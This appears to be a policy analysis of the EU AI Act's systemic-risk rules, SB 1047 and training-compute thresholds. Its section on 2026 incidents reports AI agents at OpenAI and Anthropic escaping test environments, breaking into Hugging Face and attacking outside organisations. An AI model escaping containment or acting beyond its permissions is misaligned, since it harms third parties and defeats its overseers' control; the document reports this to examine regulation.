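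The annex gives no weights to the seven criteria, and it is unclear whether a model has to meet all of them or only some. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can request a new assessment after six months, but only for detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### The provider's chance to object

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently supported and the provider cannot demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risk.

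This resembles the positive safety determination in the March 2024 draft of SB 1047, since both require the developer to prove that a danger is absent. Under the California draft, the developer would have judged its own model, whereas in the EU the Commission decides. In both cases, a company that fails to prove this may continue but must meet the special duties.

It is unclear how broad the exception is. A company has a good argument for it if a training run of more than 10^25 operations goes badly and produces a model that performs like one from three years earlier. The case is harder if the model is highly capable but the company keeps it on its own servers behind strong filters, because those filters may count as part of the product around the model rather than as characteristics of the model. If the Commission disregards them, it is judging the model by what it could do in the wrong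 hands, much as California's March draft did.

The exception also matters to a dispute over what the Commission must prove under the Act. Some readers conclude from it that the Commission must show systemic risk separately from high capability. If the two were the same, no provider could show that a highly capable model lacked systemic risk, and the exception would be pointless. The definition of systemic risk supports this reading because it includes conditions, such as a significant impact on the market, that a high benchmark score does not establish.

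The rest of the Act makes it hard to treat a separate showing of risk as a condition for entering the upper level. Article 51 classifies models by capability alone, and Article 52 puts the burden of disproving the risk on the provider. Under Recital 111, a model with high-impact capabilities should be considered to present systemic risks. The argument for a separate showing is stronger later, when a provider has to decide which risks to assess. A provider that cannot leave the upper level can still argue that a particular harm, such as biased hiring, is not specific to its model's advanced capabilities. The Commission's guidelines will not settle such questions, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

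### The special duties and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page gives the special duties in full. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks to the EU, including risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
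- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A serious incident can be far smaller than a systemic risk. It can be a single death, or serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment. The Act therefore requires providers to report relatively small harms under rules meant for large ones, which makes sense if a small accident can be a warning of a larger one.

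Article 55 does not specify which risks a provider should look for or how far it must reduce them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed, although Meta announced in 2025 that it would not. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 in some other adequate way.

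The Code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with a model in the upper level must assess:

- **Weapons.** The model makes it much easier to cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, or makes such harm much worse.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables sophisticated large-scale cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
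- **Harmful manipulation.** The model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

Three of these, all but manipulation, overlap with SB 1047's list of critical harms. A manipulation campaign that changed an election result without injuring anyone would probably not have met the Californian definition. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but the Code gives them more freedom to decide which of those to examine further.

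*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the Code measure by measure. A signatory writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios of how the harm could occur, gathers evidence from expert interviews, training data and state-of-the-art tests of the model, and then estimates the harm's probability and severity. It continues to collect information after release, with help from independent evaluators.

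The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code requires a safety margin because tests may miss some of a model's abilities and safeguards may work less well than expected. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must not put the model on the market. If the model is already on the market, the company must restrict or withdraw it, add safeguards and assess it again.

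The Act classifies a model by its capabilities, regardless of how likely anyone is to misuse them. Under the Code, the provider considers probability when it assesses risk, and the decision to release the model depends at least partly on it. The March draft of SB 1047 similarly placed a capability test before a balancing of risks.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The provider sets the acceptable level of risk, under supervision. The Code contains no maximum probability and no maximum number of deaths.

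Suppose a company sets three risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the lowest tier if it can explain published research, the middle one if it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and the highest if it can help a specialist design a new one. The company might accept a middle-tier model with strong filters, while a competitor might reject an identical model because it considers no filter good enough. Both could comply with the Code, as long as the AI Office considered their criteria appropriate. Neither the Act nor the Code settles whether a provider may accept danger A, the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $50 billion.

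The Act's general definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss, but other methods are possible. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a method of calculation that puts their product in a lower risk class. They are writing mainly about the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but companies have at least as much reason to do this when the classification affects their most valuable model.

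Letting providers write their own risk criteria has practical advantages, because they know their models best and a figure fixed in law in 2024 might have become outdated. The Commission can still demand further measures or have a model withdrawn. But it has to challenge a company's criteria without an official figure to compare them with. Under SB 1047, a court would at least have decided for itself what was unreasonable.

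### Precaution in EU law

EU law has its own rules on how much evidence a precautionary measure needs, and most of them come from disputes over food, chemicals and animal feed. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the precautionary principle was important in those fields for justifying preventive measures when the science was uncertain.

In its February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the Commission said officials should use the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. Officials should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and should review the measures as the science develops. They may also make someone responsible for producing the missing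 evidence. This approach is very different from maximin because it requires officials to weigh costs and to have some evidence that the threat is real.

The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, September 2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. Nobody had proven that this happened to a dangerous extent, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health.

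The court upheld the ban. It held that authorities do not have to wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but that they may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture". The scientific data available at the time of the decision must adequately support the risk. The court also held that authorities may not demand zero risk, since nobody can prove scientifically that a product will never do harm. This standard resembles Gardiner's requirement of a credible threat, except that a judge can check whether the authorities had evidence of the threat.

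Whether the AI Act's presumption would pass this test depends on what it presumes. The inference from computation to capability is reasonably well supported, because average performance rises fairly predictably with the amount of training. The inference from capability to danger is weaker. When legislators adopted the Act in 2024, there was little evidence that models could give real help with biological weapons or escape human control. That evidence has grown since, as the companies' own warnings in 2025 showed. A court reviewing the Act itself would look at the data from 2024, but a court reviewing a 2026 Commission decision, such as the rejection of a provider's objection, could consider what the Commission knew by then.

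The presumption based on 10^25 training operations would probably survive a legal challenge. Pfizer lost its market for virginiamycin in animal feed, whereas the provider of a systemic-risk model can still sell it and mainly has to test, secure and report on it. These duties produce the missing evidence, as the Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle recommended. The provider can also contest the classification, and the Commission can amend the thresholds. The Commission would be in a weaker legal position if it ordered a model's withdrawal, because it would need evidence about that model beyond the amount of computation used to train it.

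The rule on objections could also cause difficulty if the Commission rejected the objection of every provider that failed to prove the complete absence of systemic risk, because the court in *Pfizer* thought zero risk impossible to prove. It would be safer to read the rule as requiring strong evidence that any remaining risk is below the level the Act is concerned with, although someone would again have to specify that level.

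According to *Pfizer*, public institutions must decide what level of risk is unacceptable for society. The 2000 communication calls this an "eminently political responsibility". The Code of Practice leaves much of this decision to companies. The responsibility arguably remains public because the Commission approved the Code and supervises how companies apply it, but this argument depends on the Commission being willing to reject a company's criteria. Signatories to the Code recognise the importance of the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but this does not resolve who should decide how much of such a risk to accept.

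### The dispute of November 2023

Governments had argued over the lack of evidence before the Act was final. In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. A technical meeting on 10 November ended early because the Parliament's side thought there was nothing left to discuss.

In a joint paper later that month, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would have published basic information about each model and faced no penalties at first. The governments objected to imposing untested rules and argued that the risk lay in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They also had companies to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to compete with much larger American developers and had both lobbied against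 strict rules.

Members of the Parliament and an association of smaller technology companies argued for binding duties on model developers. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect how the developer trained it or repair its faults. If the law regulated only applications, smaller companies would be responsible for problems that only large developers could fix. Some dangers also aren't tied to a particular application. For example, a general chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes medical devices and hiring tools.

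The December 2023 compromise kept the idea of a code but tied it to binding duties and fines, and it reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable models. This spared smaller European developers most of the burden, at least until they trained larger models.

The objection to untested rules was similar to the one Newsom made to SB 1047 ten months later, and it fairly described the evidence at the time. The claim that risk lies only in applications was weaker, and it became harder to defend in 2026, when models did damage before anyone had applied them to anything.

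### Carey's criticism of the category

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that legislators used the term "systemic risk" because they did not know what general-purpose AI models would do. In finance, the term describes fairly well-documented problems, such as the failures that spread through the banking system in 2008. Carey thinks the AI Act uses it as a proxy for uncertainty, covering everything from damaged infrastructure to weakened democracy. The Act's thresholds appear to reflect a decision about risk, but they do not specify what the risk is.

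Legislators wanted a flexible test that would suit future models. One criticism is that the test relies on comparison with the most advanced models to date, so a company cannot know for certain whether its next model will match the best ones until somebody has tested them all. Carey also objects that the Act classifies a model as either having systemic risk or not, although elsewhere it adjusts its requirements to the level of risk.

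Carey uses EU fishing rules as an example of law that relies on unsettled science. Regulators set a mesh size for nets so that small fish could escape and the stock would recover. Scientists later questioned this because catching the largest fish removed the ones most likely to have large offspring. AI regulation could rest on a similarly doubtful assumption if the abilities that regulators now test for prove less dangerous than others that nobody is testing.

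Another criticism concerns who decides which risks count as systemic. The Act leaves this to the Code, and the companies that create the risks took part in the consultation on it, along with more than a thousand other participants. Carey predicts that developers will concentrate on what they can measure. The drafts Carey examined already put risks to fundamental rights on a list for "potential consideration", separate from the risks that every signatory had to address. The final Code kept a similar distinction.

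The Act also places many duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk but few on a company that builds a product on it, unless the product falls into one of the high-risk categories. This leaves a gap, because much of the harm may depend on the product, for instance on whether it gives the model access to a bank account or a power station.

Carey is right that the category stands in for uncertainty, but precautionary rules exist for dangers of unknown size, so this is less damaging than it sounds. Hacker and colleagues cite other scholars who also describe the Act's use of "systemic risk" as precaution under uncertainty. The more serious problem is that EU law requires officials to identify a possible harmful effect before they take precautions against it, and the Act's definition does this only in very broad terms. The four risks in the Code meet this requirement much better, but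 the Code is voluntary and providers can decline to sign it.

Carey objects that neither companies nor the public can predict what the law requires, but does not conclude that these models should go unregulated. The Commission's first cases may make the requirements clearer.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the agents that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks, such as running programs or searching networks, with little supervision. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

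The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. By early September it had sent its first requests for information to selected developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers, but said others had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

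On 9 October, the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. The panel also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI improving itself. Virkkunen described the requests in more detail in her opening remarks. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. In a speech five days later, Virkkunen also mentioned outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

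OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings and could start them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

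Lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents involving unreleased models, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the main question in the case. The objection rests on two provisions, which IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* sets out. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the entire Act. If an agent escapes during a test of an unreleased model, the provider can argue that the law did not yet apply.

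The Commission could argue on several grounds that development is not entirely exempt. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development, which would mean little if all development were exempt. The duty to notify can begin before a model is finished. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent operating uncontrolled on the internet is certainly in those conditions.

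None of these replies is decisive. A provider could argue that Article 55 covers a model's further development only once the model is on the market. It could also argue that an escape is not real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory and an escape is an accident.

Internal use may also bring an unreleased model under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, following recital 97, that a model can count as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. This argument is stronger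 for a model that a company's staff use every day than for one that it is only testing. Even for daily use, the argument is weakened because the Act refers to a system's "own use in the Union" and much of this work takes place in California.

If the exemption covers these tests, the Act has a gap where loss of control is most likely to appear first, in new models that only their developers have used. However, the exemption applies only until a model goes on the market, so it may not cover the tests if the agents ran on models that the companies had already released. SB 1047 would have avoided much of this argument because its duties began before training.

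## Training compute as the test of which models are covered

SB 1047's duties would have started before training, and the EU AI Act can require a company to notify the Commission of a model it hasn't finished. Nobody can test a model at that stage, so both laws begin with the amount of computation the developer plans to use, which it already knows.

### Why legislators chose computation

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a detailed case for using training compute to decide which models are covered. They accept that tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide to danger, but those tests need a finished model, take a lot of work and go out of date. Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate early and with little effort.

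A developer decides in advance how many parameters a model will have (these are mostly its weights) and how many tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, it will learn from. A common rule of thumb turns these two numbers into an estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

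Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to pre-train its 405-billion-parameter model. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 in California's SB 1047. Meta could have calculated the total before training began.

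Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Llama's total is about 200,000 times as much, so 20,000 A100s would need ten weeks at full speed, and longer in practice. A cloud company that rents out the chips can do this calculation without seeing the customer's data or weights.

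Outside checks of this kind are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested this software on customers trying to disguise their work. European and American rules have so far relied on figures that companies report themselves.

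The main reason for using computation is that it has tracked capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training computation increases. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, also argues that computation tracks capability, because the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation.

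A compute threshold is also harder to evade than a benchmark threshold. A developer who cuts computation to stay below the line will usually end up with a weaker model, but might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

### The lines and the price condition

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies regardless of a model's cost. The California Legislature set its threshold at 10^26 operations and added the condition that the computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training started. The 10^26 figure was the same as in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

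The price condition could have mattered more than the number of operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, counting only chip rental for the main training run and assuming a rather low price. At that price, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost enough for the bill to cover it.

California's threshold would also have risen without a vote if computation kept getting cheaper. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for AI chips. At that rate, $100 million would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 operations after two years and 5.3 × 10^26 after four. The EU's threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

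SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model on this scale would have counted as the developer of a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, the result would have been only a "derivative" of the original. At the 2024 price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so fine-tuning that used enough operations would also have cost enough to qualify, at least at first.

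From 2027, a state agency could have reset both computation figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. The agency could therefore have narrowed the bill's scope as far as it liked, but it could not have extended the bill to a model that cost $5 million to train, however dangerous the model was.

Regulators also have to decide which computation to count. Recital 111 of the EU Act includes work done to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning it or generating artificial data for it to learn from. Heim and Koessler would count only *pretraining*, the large initial run, because the scaling laws describe pretraining and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more computation. Yet they also report that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. At the upper end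 of that range, a model pretrained with 10^25 operations could perform like one pretrained with 2 × 10^26. This is a good reason to count the later computation, although adding 1 percent to the total would hardly reflect its effect on the model's ability.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with loss, loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The correlation between capability and risk is especially weak, because two equally capable models can pose very different risks depending on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself.

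A compute threshold is precautionary because it requires a developer to act even without evidence that its particular model is dangerous. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, also describes such thresholds as "precautionary policy", because they mainly applied to models that did not yet exist. In mid-2024, no model in use had passed 10^26 operations and only a handful had passed 10^25.

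Any rule that relies on a rough measure will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but covering more harmless ones. In the invented example below, developers release 200 models in a year, and five of them could help someone cause a catastrophe.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models missed |
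|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 60 | 4 | 56 | 1 |
| 10^26 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 2 |

The lower threshold covers 45 more models, one of which is dangerous. If thorough testing costs $1 million per model, testing all 45 costs $45 million. By expected value, this is worth paying only if the testing prevents an expected loss of at least $45 million, nine times the yearly expected loss from danger A (a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion). A regulator following maximin would choose the lower threshold if it improved the worst outcome at all.

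A threshold that is sensible for a testing requirement can be very wasteful for a delay. If the law delayed each covered model by six months, at a cost of $50 million per model, the lower threshold would cost an extra $2.25 billion to cover the same additional dangerous model.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a cruder measure should trigger a less burdensome and more provisional duty. They would use training compute as a first filter to decide which models companies should report to regulators and examine closely. The results of that examination would then determine what safeguards a model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency does something similar with contaminated land, carrying out a full assessment only if a pollutant exceeds a set concentration.

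They would also allow some precautions based on computation alone, as long as a developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. SB 1047's final text fit this condition poorly. After the Assembly removed the exemption for models that developers had cleared, even a demonstrably harmless model costing $150 million would have needed a shutdown capability and yearly audits. The EU AI Act fits the condition better, because a provider can try to show that its model presents no systemic risk.

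Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, lists one likely false alarm, a model called Metabrain from the Saudi oil company Aramco. Its training took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would put it just above the EU's line if Aramco offered it in the EU, but it is not usually counted among the world's leading models. The estimate is imprecise enough that Metabrain might be below the line.

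### Small models that outperform large ones

One of Newsom's main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that it could miss dangerous models. He argued that "smaller, specialized models" might be at least as dangerous as the ones it covered, and that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted regulators to consider where people use a system, for example whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

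Some of the worst dangers aren't tied to a particular use, which was also a difficulty in the EU's 2023 dispute. Newsom preferred to evaluate a system's actual risks, but someone has to choose which of many thousands of models to evaluate first. The veto message doesn't explain how to make that choice, whereas supporters of compute thresholds would base it on training compute.

Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, had better evidence for the claim about small models. On a public leaderboard, more and more large models were scoring below the best small ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored lower than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Hooker attributes this to cleaner training data and better training methods, which let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

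Training compute also depends on the amount of data, however, and small models often learn from far more of it. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much computation. Its better performance still supports Hooker's argument, but the gap in computation is much narrower than the gap in parameters. Both models were also well below 10^25 operations, so the comparison does not show small models outperforming the ones the laws were written for.

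Hooker's other main objection is that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Heim and Koessler largely concede this, writing that the danger of models at any given level of computation is highly uncertain. But they criticise Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what the thresholds are for, and argue that a rough number is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

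That is a fair reply to the complaint that computation ranks models badly, but a weaker one to the complaint about missed dangers, because the first filter excludes small dangerous models and no later test will examine them. Heim and Koessler expect other laws to deal with some of these models. They also think that harms such as biased hiring or leaks of private data, which Hooker notes occur with models far below either threshold, should be covered by rules that apply regardless of computation.

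Training data can also change what a model can do without changing the amount of computation. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model with the same number of operations but leaves material about cyberattacks out of one version's training data. That version would probably be worse at hacking, but a compute threshold would apply equally to both.

### ESM3, a biology model below the line

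*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about a specific small, specialised model, whereas Newsom named none. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins in roughly the way a chatbot works with sentences. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. This can help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen.

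Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. They still conclude that it would be desirable for the EU's systemic-risk duties to apply to ESM3's provider.

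According to the paper, training ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the Act's criteria for doing so include biological sequences among the types of input and output. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, such a model should normally be able to generate language, and models of physical systems are an example of what is excluded.

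Qureshi and colleagues find some support for a wider reading. Recital 98 indicates that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. The guidelines are also not binding. Still, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way, and they propose changes so that it would cover such models.

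Their case has a numerical problem. They attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, which anyone can download, but the 771 billion tokens they give for its training data imply only about 6.5 × 10^21 by the rule of thumb. The larger figure probably belongs to the biggest version, which has 98 billion parameters and which EvolutionaryScale keeps on its own servers behind safety filters. If so, the downloadable version is also below the 10^23 operations that the guidelines use as a sign of a general-purpose model. That would make it the hardest version to bring under the law, although it is the easiest to misuse.

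A general threshold low enough to cover ESM3 would also cover very many harmless models. Biden's executive order took a more practical approach and set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, but the downloadable version would not. Designating the downloadable version would also do little, since people already have copies.

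### Computation spent after training

Both laws count the computation used to make a model. A company can also devote computation to *inference*, the stage when someone uses the model. It can let the model work through a problem at length before answering, or have it try many times and keep the best result.

Repeated attempts are most useful when a right answer is easy to recognise. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer network in only 2 percent of its attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so in practice repetition can make a weak model effective at hacking without any increase in its training compute.

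Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that does more computation during use. Training compute would then fall from California's threshold to a tenth of the EU's. Ansari also describes tricks developers could use to keep training compute below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or enlarging a model that is already trained.

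Caputo (2025) anticipated this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warning that if ability no longer depended mainly on pretraining, more companies would be able to build leading models and regulators would find them harder to track. In early 2025, the largest companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of text. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models, which use more computation on each answer, were setting new records.

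Caputo also expected the EU's presumption to matter more in practice than the word suggests. The Commission can classify a model by its abilities, but it has limited staff and cannot test every model, so a compute threshold it can apply quickly is likely to become the working cutoff. In that case the Act would tend to miss models that gain their abilities during use, even though the Commission has the power to designate them.

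Training computation is still a useful measure. Someone who uses a lot of computation at inference needs a model to start from, and each attempt yields more with a better model. Ansari rejects the idea that training computation determines ability at the frontier, but still considers it a useful way to identify models that need a closer look. The objection is much stronger against a law like SB 1047, which had no other way of finding dangerous models below its cost threshold.

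### How many models are above each line

Companies know how much computation they use to train their models, but the leading ones generally do not publish it. Ritchie argued in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026) that these companies could release the figures immediately. Until they do, any public count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations is an estimate.

Epoch AI has to infer many of its figures for training compute. It estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10^25 operations, working backwards from the model's benchmark scores. This reverses the reasoning of the law, which uses computation to estimate ability. Its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25, relies partly on a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. That is consistent with the price of computation given by Heim and Koessler, which would put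 the cost of such a run at about $25 million.

The number of covered models is growing quickly. When Hooker wrote in 2024, a handful of models were above 10^25 operations, the EU's line. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above that line by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306, and that 81 would be above 10^26. The 165 and 81 are the middle of its projections. It also forecast a larger increase each year.

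In 2024 the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covered models close to the frontier, but by 2028 it may cover many ordinary ones. California's threshold is ten times higher, but if training compute for the largest models keeps growing about fourfold a year, it will grow tenfold in only about twenty months. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time.

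### Whether to move the EU's line

The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law. Under Article 51(3) (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), it must amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art, in light of developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given ability with less computation. But more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more companies, including smaller ones, cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler don't think it is obvious which way the threshold should move. They would raise it if testing showed that models just above it were fairly harmless. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well prepared society is.

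Most of the pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who has no commercial interest in the change, also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues, who recommend a threshold of 10^26 with regular reviews.

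LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February, from an internal note, that the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) said in April that tens more models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August, and the Commission had not announced a new one by early December.

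Raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models covered in 2028, according to the forecast. It would also end the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B and other models between the two thresholds, which are no less capable than they were in 2024. That is the intended result if the purpose is to follow the frontier, but if it is to keep track of models that could do serious harm, the Commission would first need evidence that the models it was dropping were safe enough.

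Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers that draws on Hooker's essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds, along with clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it sells language models, though that doesn't make the proposal bad.

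A percentage threshold keeps the regulator's workload proportional to the number of models, but it isn't tied to how dangerous they are. Suppose a law covers the top 5 percent of models by training compute. If developers release 400 models, it covers 20. If hobbyists then release another 400 small ones, it covers 40, even though the large models are no more dangerous than before. Hooker therefore also proposes using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. An index is harder to game, but it loses the main advantage of the current test, which is that a developer can calculate the result before training.

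### Covering companies instead of models

Legislators could also decide which companies, rather than which models, are dangerous enough to cover. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions "developer-focused governance" among the possible responses to the weakening of compute thresholds. The law might cover a company based on its total spending on AI research, for example, or the computation it uses in a year.

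This would deal with several of the problems above. A company that trained ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each would keep every model below the EU's threshold, despite using 9 × 10^25 in total. A law based on the company's yearly computation could cover it, and could also count inference. The company would have no reason to stop a training run just short of a threshold. Duties such as protecting weights from theft or supervising experiments would apply to everything the company does, including work on models it never releases.

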